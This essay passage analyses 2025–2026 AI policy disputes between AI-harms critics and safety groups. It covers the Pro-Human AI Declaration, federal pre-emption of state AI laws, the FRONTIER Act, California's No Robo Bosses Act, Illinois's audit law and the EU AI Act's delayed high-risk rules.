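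*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows how much a joint programme can include. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It also opposes AI monopolies and bailouts, and demands that chatbots be tested for harm to mental health before release. Developers and deployers would be legally liable, and some executives could face criminal penalties. The Future of Life Institute and Pause AI endorsed it, as did Meredith Whittaker and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation.

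AI Now and DAIR were not among the organisations listed in May. The clause on superintelligence is an obvious possible reason, though there may be others. Critics who think superintelligence will never arrive could accept a ban on it as harmless, or reject the ban because it lends credibility to an idea they consider hype.

The conflict over open weights is harder to resolve, because open release spreads power and allows scrutiny but cannot be undone. This irreversibility is a problem for the critics too, since a regulator could not enforce AI Now's deletion remedy once thousands of people had copied a model. Giving auditors confidential access instead would preserve some of the scrutiny, but it would not help small competitors.

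The cost of a licence would be a greater burden for small companies. If getting permission to train a model cost $5 million, it would take 0.5% of a $1 billion budget but half of a $10 million one. A computing threshold could exempt the smaller company. Critics who worry that licences favour big companies therefore have a reason to accept such thresholds, even though their doubts about AGI lead them to distrust them.

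### The campaign against federal pre-emption

Critics and safety groups have worked together most closely against federal pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, led a joint letter against the ban with Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups that also work on the risks of advanced AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

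That November, congressional leaders considered putting pre-emption into a defence bill. AI Now, DAIR, The Leadership Conference and several unions signed a protest letter along with Encode AI and The Alliance for Secure AI. The letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), warned of both discrimination and AI systems that help people make biological weapons. Congress left pre-emption out of the bill.

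President Trump then tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

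Free-market groups supported pre-emption. Americans for Prosperity (2026), for example, presented a temporary version as a way to promote competition and national security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's complaint about inconsistent rules is more convincing. Its president, Matt Schruers, pointed out that some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

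In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of leading developers twice a year but barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Before the draft's release, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI had joined the American Federation of Teachers and the consumer group Public Citizen in urging Trahan to abandon the talks, in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026). A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

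The draft's supporters said that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. The groups that opposed it on 18 June, in a letter that Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) describes, answered roughly as follows:

1. The draft lets states regulate how companies deploy AI, but not how they develop it.
2. A model's behaviour depends mainly on its training. A developer that has to stop its model from explaining how to build a biological weapon must therefore change how it trains the model.
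3. Companies could argue that almost any rule about a model's behaviour is really a rule about development.
4. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years in court.
5. The draft could therefore stop states from acting even if judges would have interpreted it narrowly.

Some evidence supports step 3. Opponents of a California bill to protect children from chatbots had already argued that it would force companies to change how they train their models. But many of the critics' favourite rules don't depend on training. A state can require an appeals process for welfare decisions, or forbid police to use face recognition, without anyone having to change a model. The argument works better for rules about dangerous abilities, which safety researchers care about most.

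Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would bar states from placing substantial new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate organisations that use AI. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At the beginning of December, Obernolte had not agreed to these changes and Congress had not overridden any state AI law.

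Trahan's version could satisfy both critics and safety researchers, since it would set a national minimum and let states go further. Schruers could fairly object that companies would still face different rules in different states. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to handle national and international risks and states to decide how people may use AI in areas that states already oversee, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. Unions want more. Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO's technology institute said workers need protection at the federal, state and local levels, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026).

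### California's limits on firing by software

On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which follows the critics' approach closely. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other evidence, such as witness interviews. The employer may not use a result that this person cannot corroborate, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The employer must also give the employee a written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data.

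This is a better safeguard than the human review in the Dutch benefits scandal, where officials checked files without knowing why the software had given a high score. Its weak point is the word "primarily", which the law doesn't define. An employer could avoid the duty to check the software by saying it was only one of several considerations.

Unions backed the law but got less than they wanted. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill, saying it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and would usually have required notice before an employer used the software. ITPro's *California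 bans firing by ‘robo boss’* notes that the new law leaves out gig workers, although the apps they work for often manage them almost entirely by software.

Newsom signed two related laws that take effect in January 2027. One bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions, though it has a safety exception of unclear scope. The other requires employers to say in layoff notices which jobs they are automating. Safety researchers have little reason to oppose any of these laws, but the laws do almost nothing to prevent loss of control over AI.

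### Audits, promises and a European delay

Illinois's SB 315, an audit law for developers of the most advanced models, is closer to what safety researchers want. Supporters of the Great American AI Act presented their draft as a national version of SB 315 and similar laws in California and New York. The groups that opposed the draft wanted states to be free to go further. They also complained that audits alone don't make a product safe, which would apply to SB 315 too if companies can ignore what their auditors find. Congress has passed no pre-emption law, so SB 315 has not been overridden, and Trahan's version would protect it wherever it is stricter than the federal rules.

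The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it is not illegal. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia accepted responsibility for the safety of their own AI in the agreement, which President Trump called "morally binding". In early December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

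AI Now had rejected this kind of arrangement a year earlier, writing that companies "cannot be responsible for their own self-evaluation". It cited the voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. A year later, the companies could list the tests they had run but could not show that the tests had reduced any risk. The organisations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, many of them worried about superintelligence, also want independent oversight of highly autonomous systems rather than industry self-regulation. Critics and safety groups therefore have the same basic reason to find the accord inadequate, even though both have asked for outside auditors.

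The EU has delayed its rules on the harms that the critics document most often. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, police and welfare offices use. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 but will now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Large European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and digital-rights groups opposed the delay. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, with extra requirements for the most powerful ones. Until December 2027, the Act will therefore do more about the models that worry safety researchers than about software that wrongly rejects job applicants.
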